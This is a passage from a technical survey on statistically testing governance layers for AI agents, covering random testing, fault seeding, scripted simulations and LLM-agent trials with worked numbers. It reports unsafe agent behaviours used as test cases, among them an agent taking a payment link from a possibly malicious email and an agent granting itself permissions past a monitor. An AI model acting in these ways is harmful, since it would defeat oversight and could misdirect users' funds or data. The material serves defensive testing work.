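When one test from a class passes, that also doesn't show that the others would. The six-event sequence might be harmless for an order of 50 euros but cause a violation for an order of 5,000. *Generalized Coverage Criteria for Combinatorial Sequence Testing* (2022) makes this point about test classes in general. It therefore uses clean results to update the probability of a bug in each class, rather than marking the class as cleared.

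### When a few random tests are enough

Random testing still finds many subtle bugs quickly. For example, Jepsen, Kyle Kingsbury's framework for testing distributed databases, sends random operations to several servers while randomly cutting the network between them. Majumdar and Niksic (2018), in *Why Is Random Testing Effective for Partition Tolerance Bugs?*, explain its success by counting small combinations instead of whole executions.

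Suppose there are m combinations to cover, and a random test covers any given one with probability at least p. The chance that N independent tests all miss a particular combination is at most (1 − p)^N, so the chance that they miss at least one of the m is at most m(1 − p)^N. To keep this below ε, it is enough to run

N = (ln m − ln ε) / p

tests. The number of combinations enters only through its logarithm, while p enters directly. A test can therefore cover a very large number of combinations cheaply, provided none of them is rare.

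A bug in a system tested with Jepsen may appear only when two particular servers cannot communicate. With 100 servers, there are 4,950 pairs and more than 10^29 ways to divide the servers into two groups. Majumdar and Niksic prove that 17 random divisions are still enough to separate every pair at least once with 95% probability, and that eight are enough for five servers.

They also work through a bug in etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several servers. After a network failure split the servers into two groups, a server in the smaller group could return an old value that the larger group had already changed. Each random event combines a network split with two operations, which gives 2,250 possible events in a simplified model with five servers. Of these, 60 expose the bug, so 61 random events have at least an 80% chance of finding it. The bug is easy to find because it has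 60 triggers, whereas defect B has one.

The formula gives about 610 runs to cover all 1,000 of the purchasing agent's three-event sequences with 95% probability. Covering all million six-event sequences takes about 1.24 million runs, only about six times as many as finding defect B alone.

The same calculation can help a tester decide how often to inject faults. Suppose a test can switch 20 faults on or off. If each is on in half of the runs, 97 runs cover every on-off setting of every group of three faults with 95% probability. If each is on in 1% of runs, covering only the cases where all three are on takes about 10 million runs. But at the 50% rate, an average run has ten active faults, so the agent may fail before it attempts a payment.

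*Testing Noninterference, Quickly* (2014) tested whether a simple simulated machine leaked secret data. Exposing the hardest bugs required programs of at least 10 to 15 instructions, far too long for naive exhaustive testing. Better ways of generating random programs found bugs many orders of magnitude faster.

It is uncertain how far Jepsen's success carries over to other defects. Majumdar and Niksic chose their combinations after studying bugs that Jepsen had found, so their sample could not include bugs that random testing had missed. Almost all the bugs they studied needed only a few servers and operations. They also accept that some failures occur only in extremely rare combinations of events.

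### A guarantee for bugs that depend on timing

For concurrency bugs, a tester can calculate a minimum chance of detection in each run without knowing where the bug is. These bugs appear only when threads, the parts of a program that run at the same time, take their steps in certain orders. *A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs* (Burckhardt, Kothari and colleagues, 2010) introduced probabilistic concurrency testing, which chooses the order with a small number of random decisions.

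A simple random test flips a coin at every step to decide which thread runs next. Suppose a program has two threads and fails only if the first finishes its 20 steps before the second starts. The coin would have to pick the first thread 20 times in a row, which happens about once in a million runs. Burckhardt and colleagues instead give each thread a random priority at the start and always run the highest-priority thread that can continue. This finds the bug in about half of the runs, because the first thread is equally likely to get the higher or lower priority.

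Other bugs require the program to switch threads at a particular moment. For these, the method picks a few random steps at which the running thread drops to a lower priority. If a bug has depth d, the method uses d − 1 such steps and finds the bug in each run with probability at least

1 / (n × k^(d−1)).

Here n is the largest number of threads the program creates, and k is the largest number of steps it executes across all threads. The depth d is the smallest number of ordering constraints that are enough to trigger the bug, where each constraint requires one step to happen before another. *Hitting Families of Schedules for Asynchronous Programs* (2016) counts events instead of constraints, so a bug that needs only one event to precede another has depth 2 there and depth 1 here.

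Pbzip2, a file compression program, had a bug of depth 2 in a test with 4 threads and 1,981 steps. Burckhardt and colleagues' method guarantees at least a 1/(4 × 1,981) chance of triggering the bug in each run, or about 1 in 7,900, so about 23,700 runs would find it with 95% probability even in the worst case. They ran the program a million times with their method, and the bug appeared in 70% of runs. A million ordinary stress runs under heavy load never triggered it.

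The measured rate was much higher than the guarantee because the implementation delays the end of the main thread, which satisfies one of the two constraints. Measured rates can also exceed the guarantee because a bug often has several triggers, whose probabilities add up. But one of the six programs with measured rates fell below its guarantee, at 49.2% instead of 50%, because the implementation also changes priorities to stop threads from waiting forever.

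Ordinary stress testing did poorly because its runs kept repeating the same orders of events. In a program with 168 possible pairs of events, it covered no more than 20% of the pairs in 8,192 runs and found no new ones afterwards. The priority-based method eventually covered all 168.

The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. A bug of depth 3 in a program the size of Pbzip2 would be guaranteed only a 1 in 15.7 million chance of being found. *Variable and Thread Bounding for Systematic Testing of Multithreaded Programs* (2012) improves the guarantee for bugs that involve only a few of a program's variables, and argues that most bugs do. The guarantee's usefulness also depends on the hypothesis that most concurrency bugs have low depth, and the evidence for that hypothesis comes from bugs that people had already found.

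The method could be useful for testing several agents that share a budget or an approval. If four agents make 200 calls in total and a violation needs two ordering constraints, each run is guaranteed at least a 1 in 800 chance of finding the defect, and about 2,400 runs will find it with at least 95% probability. The test software must control the order of the calls and use scripted or recorded proposals so that the inputs stay the same. The guarantee covers only the order of execution, so reordering calls will not find a defect that depends on an unusual purchase order if no test includes one.

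### Estimating what remains unseen

A tester who cannot calculate these probabilities in advance can look at how much new behaviour the suite is still producing. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies a method from ecology to fuzzing, which tests a program on many automatically generated inputs. Ecologists who have counted the species in a sample of insects use the method to estimate how likely the next insect is to belong to an unseen species. Böhme treats each input as an insect and each kind of program behaviour as a species.

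The Good-Turing estimate of this probability is

f₁ / n,

where n is the number of inputs and f₁ is the number of behaviours seen exactly once. The reasoning is that if a tester removed one input at random, f₁/n is the chance that its behaviour would be missing from the rest. That makes it a natural estimate of how often one more input would show something new.

In Böhme's example, a fuzzer called AFL tested an image library for 12 hours. It generated 63.6 million inputs and exercised 447 paths through the program exactly once, so the estimated probability that the next input would take a new path was about 0.000007, or one in 142,000. After 24 hours the estimate had fallen to 0.0000008. The fuzzer found no crash in a week of testing.

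Böhme correctly argues that the probability of new behaviour is also an upper bound on the probability of an error, because any remaining error must belong to a behaviour not yet seen. But the bound is loose. If the fuzzer's sampling had been stable, the rule of three would have given an upper bound of about 0.00000005 after the same 12 hours, roughly 150 times lower. Good-Turing adds an estimate of how much more the test would reveal if it continued.

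A related formula estimates the total number of behaviours by adding roughly f₁²/(2f₂) to the number already seen, where f₂ is the number seen exactly twice. In the same example, the estimate was about 6,370 paths after 12 hours and about 5,200 after 24. The fuzzer had found 5,392 by the end of the week, so the first estimate was probably too high. The second was certainly too low, which made the reported coverage of 98% after one day too optimistic.

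For the purchasing agent, the estimate depends on how the tester classifies behaviour. The 10,000 runs contain 150,000 six-event sequences, and about 129,000 of these appear only once, so the estimate is 86%. This correctly indicates that most six-event sequences are still missing. If the tester uses four-event sequences, every one appears several times and the estimate is zero, even though defect B remains. If the tester only distinguishes clean runs from violations, a clean suite always gives an estimate of zero, which is the same problem the standard error has.

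Good-Turing also assumes that the generator's probabilities stay roughly the same. AFL changes them by building on inputs that revealed new behaviour, which can make predictions less accurate. Ten minutes into one test, a related method predicted that AFL would reach 71.7% of the program's statements after another five minutes, but it reached 83.3%. Böhme found that such errors tend to shrink as testing continues.

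The estimate applies only to inputs the generator can produce. Böhme assumes that the same input always produces the same behaviour, so a tester of language-model agents would have to treat the model's random choices as part of the input. An error counts only if the checker can detect it.

### Seeding defects on purpose

A developer can measure how well a suite finds defects by inserting known ones. The previous section used seeded defects to estimate how often the checker detects a violation. Here the developer changes the gate, for example by making it lose its record of a revocation under certain conditions, and runs the entire suite to see whether any run triggers the fault and the checker reports the resulting violation. Repeating this with many different faults gives the share that the suite detects.

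*ProbTest* (2025) presents a method for testing programs that make random choices. The researchers inserted bugs into a skip list, a data structure whose layout depends on random choices, and ran the test 1,000 times for each bug to estimate the chance of detection. The test caught most bugs at least 99% of the time, and caught the two that needed very rare conditions 95.5% and 96% of the time, so all of them met the 95% target. The researchers could meet it because they knew the probability of the rarest relevant structure and chose the number of runs accordingly, which a developer looking for unknown defects cannot do.

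Random tests can do much worse on a complex system. *CLOTHO* (2019) presents a tool for finding errors in databases whose copies can temporarily disagree, and compares it with random tests built on Jepsen. The comparison used a simulated business application with 21 consistency requirements, such as rules that totals must match. The random tests violated only 14 of them.

A detection rate applies to defects similar to the seeded ones. If a developer seeds the purchasing agent's gate with ten defects that need three events and ten that need four, a suite of 10,000 runs will almost certainly find all 20, but it has only a 14% chance of finding defect B. Developers tend to seed faults they can easily imagine, which often have simple triggers, so a perfect score may be weak evidence about faults that nobody imagined.

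The developer learns more by seeding defects with progressively rarer triggers and noting where detection starts to fail. For the purchasing agent, that happens when the trigger is five or six consecutive events. The developer can then say which kinds of defect the suite would probably have found, but not whether the gate contains any of the rarer kinds.

### Auditing the test cases with a language model

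Many agent benchmarks use a fixed list of scenarios, written by people and language models, instead of a random generator. Their most important omissions are scenarios that nobody wrote, which repeated runs cannot reveal. *Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan et al., 2026) presents SafeAudit, which uses a language model to look for these missing scenarios.

SafeAudit gives a language model descriptions of an agent's tools and has it propose 25 patterns, each a chain of tool calls with a point where it could go wrong. For example, a search might return two matching contacts, and the agent might send a confidential file to the wrong one. The model then turns each pattern into 20 concrete test cases with different users and circumstances, 500 in total.

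To decide which generated cases an existing benchmark already covers, Chen and colleagues have a language model turn each of the benchmark's own cases into a rule that would prevent the unsafe behaviour. They reduce these to between 7 and 20 rules per environment (a set of tools, such as those for email or travel booking). They give the agent the rules one after another, rerun the generated cases, and remove each case once another language model judges the agent's behaviour safe. The uncovered rate is the share of all generated cases that are still unsafe after the last rule.

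The experiments covered three benchmarks, with four environments each, and used three inexpensive language models as agents. The share of unsafe behaviours left uncovered ranged from 5.6% to 78% and averaged about 31% over the 36 combinations of environment and model. According to the paper's summary, more than 20% of unsafe behaviours remained uncovered, but the rate was below 20% in 17 of the 36 combinations, including all 12 for AgentHarm, a benchmark of deliberately harmful requests. Among the stronger models tested on five environments, GPT-5 had rates between 6.6% and 13.4%, and Qwen3-32B between 27.8% and 46.4%.

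These percentages are shares of the cases SafeAudit generated, so they do not measure how much of the space of unsafe behaviour a benchmark misses. SafeAudit instructs the model to discard patterns that simple rules would easily block, which makes sense for finding gaps but raises the uncovered rate. The rate also depends on how well the agent follows rules, because a case can count as uncovered when the agent ignores or misapplies a relevant rule. In the email environment, the rate was 9.8% for GPT-5 and 45% for Qwen3-32B with the same benchmark.

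The judge's errors also affect the measured rate. With a different judge, the rate for one agent in the email environment fell from 56.4% to 45.8%. Because each case can receive many verdicts and a single "safe" verdict removes it, an occasionally lenient judge also lowers the rate. The individual cases are more convincing than the percentages. In one, the agent replied to the correct invoice email but took the payment link from a different, possibly malicious email. A developer of a purchasing agent could add that case to a test suite.

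Chen and colleagues call their method systematic enumeration but do not claim it is complete, because there is no limit to the possible unsafe interactions. Even the possible tool chains are too numerous for 25 patterns to cover. Some of the environments have 40 tools, which allow 64,000 ordered chains of three calls and more than 100 million of five. Most of these chains would make no sense as a task, but the language model generates plausible-looking ones without going through the rest to rule them out.

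The paper reports that the uncovered rate rises as SafeAudit generates more cases and then levels off, and it presents this as evidence of progress towards coverage. The plateau could mean that few kinds of failure remain, or equally that the model has started generating cases similar to its earlier ones. The data cannot distinguish these explanations, for the same reason that Good-Turing cannot count behaviours that the generator is unable to produce. An enumeration can be complete only if it covers a finite set defined in advance, such as all chains of up to three calls with fixed arguments, and a program checks every member.

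## Simulations with scripted agents

Running a language model thousands of times is slow and expensive, so developers often replace it in large tests with a scripted agent, an ordinary program that chooses actions at random or by fixed rules. The 60,000 cases in *VeriWeave Govern*, for example, come from such a simulation. But the developer decides how often and in what ways the agent attempts a violation, so the simulation tests only the governance layer.

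### Building the suite

The method is a form of property-based testing, in which a programmer states a property that should hold for every valid input and a library checks it on many generated inputs. Well-known libraries include QuickCheck for Haskell and Hypothesis for Python. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes the two parts the programmer has to write, a generator that draws the inputs and an oracle that decides whether the program handled each one correctly. When the program is a gate, the input is a sequence of events, the property is the invariant, and the oracle is the checker.

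A developer testing the purchasing agent would start with the generator. The invented example draws ten equally likely events, but a realistic generator would also draw amounts, suppliers and arrival times. It would have to follow the rules of the system, for example that a receipt cannot arrive before its order. Naziri and colleagues point out that a failure on an invalid input is usually a false alarm, so a generator that breaks these rules wastes the developer's time.

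The simplest scripted agent proposes whatever the generator draws. A rule-based agent reacts to results, for example by ordering from the cheapest supplier and, if the gate refuses, splitting the order in two and trying again. This matters because some violations happen only after a refusal, but the agent tries only the workarounds its author thought of.

The developer then adds faults, such as an approval service timeout, a duplicate message, or a process crash between sending a payment and recording it. The test software passes every proposed action through the enforcement code and saves the state before and after each one.

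The checker reads this record and looks for violations, but it can be correct and still too weak to catch some faults. Naziri and colleagues give the example of a test that checks whether a sorting function's output is in order. A function that loses some of the elements would pass that test. Similarly, a checker that only looks for an approval before each payment would pass a gate that lets the agent pay the same invoice twice.

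Sometimes the developer can't easily state the right answer for each run, but can say how two runs should compare. A check based on such a comparison is called a metamorphic oracle. For example, adding a request for a quote to a run should not change whether the gate allows a later payment. A gate with defect A breaks this rule, because a request for a quote between the revocation and the payment makes it block the payment. The oracle would detect the defect without using any information about approvals.

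A failed run can be reproduced from its seed. The library then shortens it, a process called shrinking. It deletes an event, reruns the test, and keeps the deletion if the invariant still fails. A typical 20-step run that triggers defect A takes about 20 reruns to reduce to *approve*, *revoke*, *pay*. A developer can see the cause much more easily in those three events than in the original 20. Shrinking depends on reruns behaving the same way, which is another reason to use a scripted agent.

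### Real and assumed enforcement

Two simulations can look similar even though one uses the product's actual code as the gate and the other uses a random draw that blocks each attempted violation with a probability of, say, 0.9. In the second simulation, about 100 of 1,000 attempts will get through, as the developer could have calculated in advance.

A developer can tell the two simulations apart by asking whether a mistake in the product's gate could change the result. It could in the first simulation but not in the second, which never runs the gate's code.

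Assumed rates are still useful when their combined effect is hard to calculate, for example when refused actions queue for a limited number of human reviewers. The result is a forecast that is only as good as the assumptions. Some simulations fall between the two kinds because they apply the actual rule but leave out the rest of a product's software, such as databases, message formats and several processes running at once.

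### Purchase orders under five regimes

*SARC* (Besanson, 2026) reports a simulation of this intermediate kind. SARC is a governance architecture that assigns each rule to a particular point in the agent's loop. Each simulated episode consists of 1,000 purchase orders, 13.5% of which go to first-time suppliers. The order amounts follow a log-normal distribution with a median of about 4,900 euros, so most orders are small and a few are very large.

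The three rules are that orders above 50,000 euros need approval, first-time suppliers need a review, and the agent should slow down once it has spent 475,000 euros within 24 hours. The agent's reward is the total amount it spends, which gives it a reason to break all three. Besanson ran five ways of enforcing the rules with 50 seeds each and reported the average number of violations per episode.

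| Regime | Orders above the limit executed without approval | First-time suppliers without review | Times over the spending threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit after execution | 26.8 ± 1.4 | 132.3 | 949.8 |
| Filter on the agent's output | 19.4 ± 1.1 | 132.7 | 947.4 |
| Fixed workflow rules | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 129.0 | 935.6 |
| General policy engine | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 | 937.1 |
| SARC | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 | 98.8 |

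As Besanson acknowledges, SARC is not the only regime that scores zero for orders above the limit. The workflow rules, which are little more than an if-statement before each order, also score zero. Any regime that compares the amount with 50,000 before execution, and never makes a mistake, must score zero on every seed.

The 26.8 is just as predictable. With these parameters, 2.66% of orders exceed 50,000 euros, which gives 26.6 per episode, and an audit after execution stops none of them. Chance variation in the order amounts would produce the ±1.4 by itself. The simulated output filter catches a quarter of these orders by assumption, which leaves about 20, close to the reported 19.4.

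A reader who wants to treat SARC's zero as statistical evidence has three ways to count the trials, using the formula for clean runs.

| Unit | Number without a violation | 95% upper bound | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episode | 50 | 5.8% of episodes | Episodes are independent |
| Order | 50,000 | 0.006% of orders | Orders within an episode are also independent |
| Order above the limit | about 1,340 | 0.22% of such orders | Each has the same independent chance of getting through |

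The 1,340 is an estimate, 50 times the 26.8 that went through under the audit. It seems about right, judging by the number of cases SARC sent to a person. If SARC escalated every order above the limit and every first-time supplier, the expected number of escalations would be 158 per episode, and Besanson reports 160.2 ± 3.3.

Treating orders as independent is reasonable for the approval rule, because the simulation draws each order's amount separately and the rule depends only on that amount. It would be wrong for the spending rule, which depends on earlier orders.

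The bound per order above the limit is the most relevant to the gate, since only those orders were exposures. For a gate made of ordinary code, it is an upper bound on the share of these amounts that the gate gets wrong, weighted by how often the generator draws them. A gate that misread every amount of a million euros or more would still pass all 50 episodes about 79% of the time, because the generator draws such an amount only about once in 210,000 orders.

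Besanson also ran SARC with deliberate errors in the gate. When the gate failed to run for 5% of the orders above the limit, there were 1.20 violations per episode. When it misjudged 10% of them, there were 2.52. With both errors at once, there were 3.66 ± 0.59. Multiplying 26.6 by the chance that at least one of the two errors occurs, 1 − 0.90 × 0.95, predicts 3.86. The violation counts were therefore roughly the assumed error rates times the number of opportunities for a violation.

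Besanson concludes from these runs that SARC's remaining violations depend on enforcement errors rather than on how often the environment offers an opportunity. The runs do not support the claim about opportunity, because they all used the same distribution of order amounts. The probability of a violation is still the probability of an attempt multiplied by the probability that it escapes the gate, so the number of opportunities matters unless the gate is perfect. With a 5% error rate, twice as many orders above the limit would lead to about twice as many violations.

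SARC has a large advantage on the spending threshold because it is the only regime that slows the agent down after spending crosses the threshold. Besanson expects that a general policy engine with the same response would do about as well.

### Crash recovery and the choice of invariant

Ma and Wu ran their actual control software, GuardrailLoop, in a simulated robot-training project, with a fixed table of rules replacing a language model as the planner. GuardrailLoop is meant to continue correctly after a crash. They crashed it at 24 points: before, during and after each of six stages of work, at three moments in training, and at three moments in an idle phase. They did this with ten seeds, for a total of 240 crashes, and compared each restarted run with an uninterrupted run that used the same seed.

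The first check compared outcomes, including the final decision, the computing time charged, the evaluation results and the saved versions of the model. All 240 matched. The second check compared the sequence of steps, ignoring clock times and the normal records of a restart. Only 210 matched, because in the other 30 the software had called the planner twice.

These 30 crashes happened after the planner had returned an answer but before the software had saved it. After restarting, the software had no record of the answer and called the planner again. The planner always returns the same answer for the same input, so the second call did not affect the outcome. A language model might return a different answer the second time, and Ma and Wu accept that their result depends on the deterministic planner.

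A purchasing agent could have the same fault with more serious consequences. Suppose it sends a payment, crashes before recording it, and sends it again after restarting. The ledger would show one payment, but the supplier would have received two. A check of the final ledger would miss the error, but a check that the agent never pays an invoice twice would catch it if the test also recorded calls to the bank.

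The same three of the 24 crash points caused the repeated call with every seed, so 30 out of 240 should not be read as a failure rate of 12.5%. If the researchers had listed twice as many harmless points, the percentage would have fallen without any improvement in the software. The rule of three, which would give an upper bound of about 1.2% from the 240 matching outcomes, is also unsuitable because the ten seeds mostly repeated the same 24 cases. Ma and Wu therefore call their counts outcomes over enumerated cases and explicitly not "IID reliability estimates" (IID means independent and identically distributed). Estimating reliability would require knowing how often real crashes happen at each point.

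Listing the crash points was still the better design for finding this fault, because the moment between receiving an answer and saving it can be very short, and random crash times might rarely hit it.

In another 200 runs, Ma and Wu checked their limit on computing time at every entry in the ledger. The largest excess was about 10⁻¹⁴ hours, a rounding error. Their invariant allowed a tolerance of 10⁻⁹ hours, without which the checker would have reported false violations. Developers of spending limits can avoid this problem by storing money as whole cents.

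### When the labels come from the same rules

For each of its 30 seeds, *VeriWeave Govern* generates 2,000 cases and trains a new scoring model that decides whether the system should accept a document as evidence. All the cases with that seed share the model, so one poorly trained model could cause many errors. The researchers therefore sensibly calculate their intervals from 30 results, one per seed, and reject what they call "the fiction" that all 60,000 cases are independent draws from a real deployment. The average accuracy was 98.9%, with an interval from 98.8% to 99.0%.

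The system never allowed an action whose correct label was deny or send for review. If each seed counts as one trial, this result gives an upper bound of 9.5% on the chance that another seed of 2,000 cases would contain such an error.

However, the paper states that the program which produced the labels encodes the same rules about evidence and review as the system. The zero therefore shows that the two programs agree. If the researchers had misunderstood a policy and made the same mistake in both, the test would not have revealed it.

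The paper's other evaluation used 150 cases based on EU and Austrian rules. Two people labelled the cases separately and agreed on every one. The system's accuracy fell to 80%, and in all 30 errors it sent an action for review that both people would have allowed. It again allowed nothing that they would have denied or sent for review, but only 70 cases tested this, so the upper bound on the rate of such errors is 4.2%. The system's caution was much clearer with these independent labels than in the 60,000 cases with matching rules.

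### When the output restates the input

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* includes a clearer example of a circular result. Its governance system for robots has a monitor that watches for violations during an action. The simulation sets the monitor's probability of detecting a violation to 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, depending on the environment. The four environments are equally common, so the average probability is 0.60. In 1,000 trials, the monitor detected 61.3% of violations.

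The paper proves that the expected detection rate equals the weighted average of these probabilities, and presents the 61.3% as empirical confirmation. The proof is correct for its simple model, but the agreement mainly shows that the simulation ran as programmed. It does not show how often a real robot's sensors would detect a person entering the workspace.

The researchers raise the problem of circularity themselves. To address it, they used the same detection probability in every environment and raised it from 0 to 1. The detection rate rose from zero to 96.4%, which they take as evidence of a genuine trade-off between missed violations and false alarms. But the detection rate would also rise with the assumed probability in a circular simulation. The simulation also did not make false alarms more frequent at higher settings, so it could measure only the missed violations side of the trade-off.

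The monitor detected only 46.9% of violations when its detection probability was set to 0.6, and only 31.8% when it was set to 0.4. Much of the shortfall comes from a rule in the program that makes the monitor ignore people near the robot unless the setting is above 0.7. People near the robot account for one sixth of the violations, so the expected rates under this rule are about 50% and 33%. The sweep did reveal the effect of this rule. According to the paper, the results follow the theory at every setting, but they fall below it at every nonzero setting listed.

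Statistical tests do not make a circular result more convincing. The paper reports that its system differs from the alternatives with p < 0.001 and by as much as 43 standard deviations. Most of the alternatives have no monitor during execution, so their detection rate is zero with every seed, and testing against them confirms only that a rate of about 0.6 is higher than zero.

Prakash, Lind and Sisodia (2026), in *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare*, simulated groups of agents in three invented hospital organisations. They compared their governance framework with two simpler ones and with no governance, running each combination of organisation and governance approach 1,000 times, for 12,000 runs in total. Each run covered six months and generated problems at assumed rates, such as an agent whose owner had left or one that read too many patient records.

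They assumed that their framework would eventually detect between 78% and 92% of problems, depending on the type, and that it would start at 50% of this effectiveness in the first month and reach 97% in the sixth. Multiplying the eventual detection rates by the six-month average effectiveness of 78% gives rates between 61% and 72%. The simulation's "observed" rates were slightly higher, between 62% and 74%, because the number of agents grows, which gives more weight to the later months.

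Prakash and colleagues accurately describe their results as model-based projections rather than observed performance. The 12,000 runs made the averages very precise but could not make the assumed detection rates more realistic. If the framework detected only half as many problems in practice as assumed, the projected rate would be about twice the real one, however many runs the researchers added.

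Their sensitivity analysis is of some practical use because it shows which assumptions matter most. When the framework's effectiveness stalled at 74% instead of reaching 97%, incidents per agent per month rose from 0.111 to 0.186. A faster start that reached 99% lowered the rate only to 0.106. If the model is roughly right, a hospital that wanted to replace one assumption with a measurement could first check whether adoption stalls.

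### What scripted simulations do well

A scripted simulation can repeat the same situations with and without a control. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) does this for an agent that plans the evacuation of injured soldiers. A monitor tests each proposed tool call on a copy of the simulated world and executes it only if the result breaks no rule. The scripted planner looks for the fastest facility and has no information about which facilities may receive a casualty's medical record. If the monitor refuses a call, the planner reads the reason and tries another facility or requests the missing permission.

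The researchers generated 400 missions by varying conditions such as whether the fastest facility was forbidden and whether an officer had already given permission. The planner broke a rule in 77.0% of missions without the monitor and in none with it (95% interval up to 1.0%). It delivered the record in every mission without the monitor and in 85.0% with it. The other 60 missions failed because no permitted facility was reachable.

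The 77.0% reflects how often the generator made the forbidden choice attractive, so it does not predict how often a real planner would break the rules. The difference between the two conditions is more meaningful because only the monitor changed, so the monitor must have caused it. The monitor was also tested often, since it had to refuse at least one call in each of 308 missions.

Random cases also exposed an error that the researchers' hand-written tests had missed. Before sharing a medical record, the agent needs permission for the organisation that will receive it. One part of the code looked up this permission under the receiving organisation's name, but another part used the receiving computer's security domain. In the hand-written attack, the agent had no permission at all, so both lookups correctly found nothing. The random generator also produced 33 legitimate requests with permission,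 and the monitor refused them all.

This error caused wrong refusals, not violations. The monitor would have scored perfectly on a suite that contained only attacks, so developers should include legitimate actions even when they care mostly about violations. After Kekatos and colleagues corrected the error, the monitor missed no attacks and made no wrong refusals in 400 generated cases in each of two settings, evacuation and military supply.

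Kekatos and colleagues' generator varied the details of seven known types of case, and they warn that the results are weak evidence about unknown types. They found more serious errors when they looked for other ways to reach a forbidden result. Three tools, which created, copied and summarised records, could put a protected record in a forbidden place without any check. The agent could also grant itself the permissions it needed. The researchers found these errors after completing the rest of the evaluation, so the random cases had not revealed them. They corrected the errors and reran all the experiments.

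To prevent a repeat, they added a test that tries a forbidden destination with every tool that can place a record. There are only five such tools, so testing them all takes less work and is more reliable than waiting for a random sequence to include the right one. They also compared their own code for checking timing and order rules with MonPoly, an existing monitoring program. On the 18 hand-written evacuation runs, both flagged the same six of 32 moments. This is good evidence that the code applies the written rules correctly, but not that the rules themselves are right.

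Simulations also let a developer remove one control at a time and see which violations the system then allows. In *VeriWeave Govern*, removing the check on evidence caused the system to wrongly allow 28.7% of all cases. The figure was 21.2% for removing the rule that a denial overrides any permission, and 0.08% for removing the check for contradictory evidence. Each control therefore stops some violations that the others miss, but the percentages depend on how often the generator draws such violations, so they do not rank the controls by their importance in practice.

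The complete system made the wrong decision in about 1.1% of cases, always by being too cautious or by confusing two kinds of refusal. Removing the check on evidence also eliminated all of these errors, so the experiment shows a drawback of the check as well as its benefit.

Removing controls one at a time can be misleading when two of them stop the same violations. Removing either one changes nothing, so both look unnecessary, but the system fails if a developer removes both. A scripted simulation takes little enough compute to test pairs as well, since six controls form only 15 pairs.

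Because these suites take little compute to run, they are also useful whenever a developer changes the gate. Running the old cases again shows which decisions have changed, and *VeriWeave Govern* recommends inspecting the newly allowed, newly reviewed and newly denied actions before a new policy takes effect. The developer should save the generated events as well as the seed, because if the new code draws one more random number than the old code, the same seed can produce a completely different run. Shortened failing runs are also worth saving, since they quickly show whether an old defect has returned.

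The strongest evidence that random tests find implementation errors is confirmation of the bugs by people who did not write the tests. Naziri and colleagues had a language model write property-based tests for ten widely used programs, including the database PostgreSQL and the compiler GCC, and sent 180 bug reports to the programs' maintainers. Others had independently reported 44 of the bugs. Of the remaining 136, the maintainers had confirmed 65, fixed 23 and rejected three, and had not yet answered the rest.

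Most of the bugs were wrong results rather than crashes, so tests could detect them only by checking a stated property. The researchers found that tests work poorly when a program does not expose the behavior the property concerns. For example, a test could determine how the scheduling program cronie had read a line of its settings only by exceeding one of the program's limits. A governance layer that reports only "allowed" or "blocked" has a similar problem. If it also records which approval it relied on, the checker can catch a payment that the gate allowed for the wrong reason, even when a valid approval was in force.

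## Trials with language-model agents

In a scripted simulation, the author decides how often the agent attempts a violation, such as paying without approval. When a language model chooses the actions, developers can find that rate only by running the agent. These trials are slow and expensive, and their results apply only to the model, prompt and tools tested.

### How much identical runs differ

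In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much results vary across repeated runs of the same agent. They used 500 tasks from SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark in which an agent fixes reported problems in software projects and automated tests check the result. They combined three open-weight models with two scaffolds (the software that runs the agent's loop and provides its tools) and two temperature settings, which control the randomness of the model's output. They ran each of the 12 combinations on the benchmark ten times, producing 60,000 trajectories.

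For each combination, the share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of the ten runs. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points.

Runs can differ even at a temperature of zero, where a model should always choose the most probable next token (a word or part of a word). Rounding errors depend on the hardware and on how the server groups requests, and they can change the model's choice when two tokens are almost equally probable. Qwen3-32B solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the tasks in each of ten runs at temperature zero with the same scaffold.

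A tiny difference can change the rest of a run because the model's earlier output becomes part of its input. In one example, also at temperature zero, two runs were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put the new code in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task. One clean run therefore does not show that the next run of the same task would be clean, even at temperature zero.

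Changing the set-up had much larger effects. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at a temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at zero. Devstral-2 solved 63.5% with one scaffold and 34.9% with the other. Bjarnason and colleagues measured success rather than violations, but both depend on which actions the agent chooses. A developer who changes the scaffold, prompt or model version therefore has no reason to assume that the violation probability stays the same.

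### Repeating tasks and sampling new ones

A developer who can do 10,000 runs has to choose between many tasks and many repeats of each task. Repeats only measure how an agent behaves on the tasks in the suite, so the developer has to add new tasks to learn how it behaves on others.

DeepSWE-preview with one of the scaffolds reliably solved some coding tasks and almost never solved others. It solved 34.4% of the tasks on average. If every task had the same 34.4% chance of success, the agent would solve only 0.5% of them in all five attempts and fail 12% of them all five times. The actual figures were 15.5% and 47.1%.

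The standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points for this combination. With 500 tasks, this implies a correlation of roughly 0.5 between two attempts at the same task. By the design-effect formula, the 5,000 attempts provide about as much information about new tasks as 900 attempts at different tasks. Even with unlimited repeats of the same 500 tasks, the standard error of the success rate on new tasks would be about 1.5 points.

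Bjarnason and colleagues recommend about nine runs per agent to detect an improvement of 2 points, and 36 to detect one of 1 point. These run counts suit a comparison of two agents on the same 500 tasks, but they do not account for uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

The choice matters even more for violations. Suppose 2% of a purchasing agent's tasks include a forwarded email that looks like an approval, and half of the runs on those tasks end in an unapproved payment. If no other task leads to a violation, the overall violation probability is 1%. Four suites of 10,000 runs each would have very different chances of missing these violations.

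| Different tasks | Runs of each task | Chance that the suite finds no violation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 82% |
| 50 | 200 | 36% |
| 100 | 100 | 13% |
| 500 | 20 | 0.004% |

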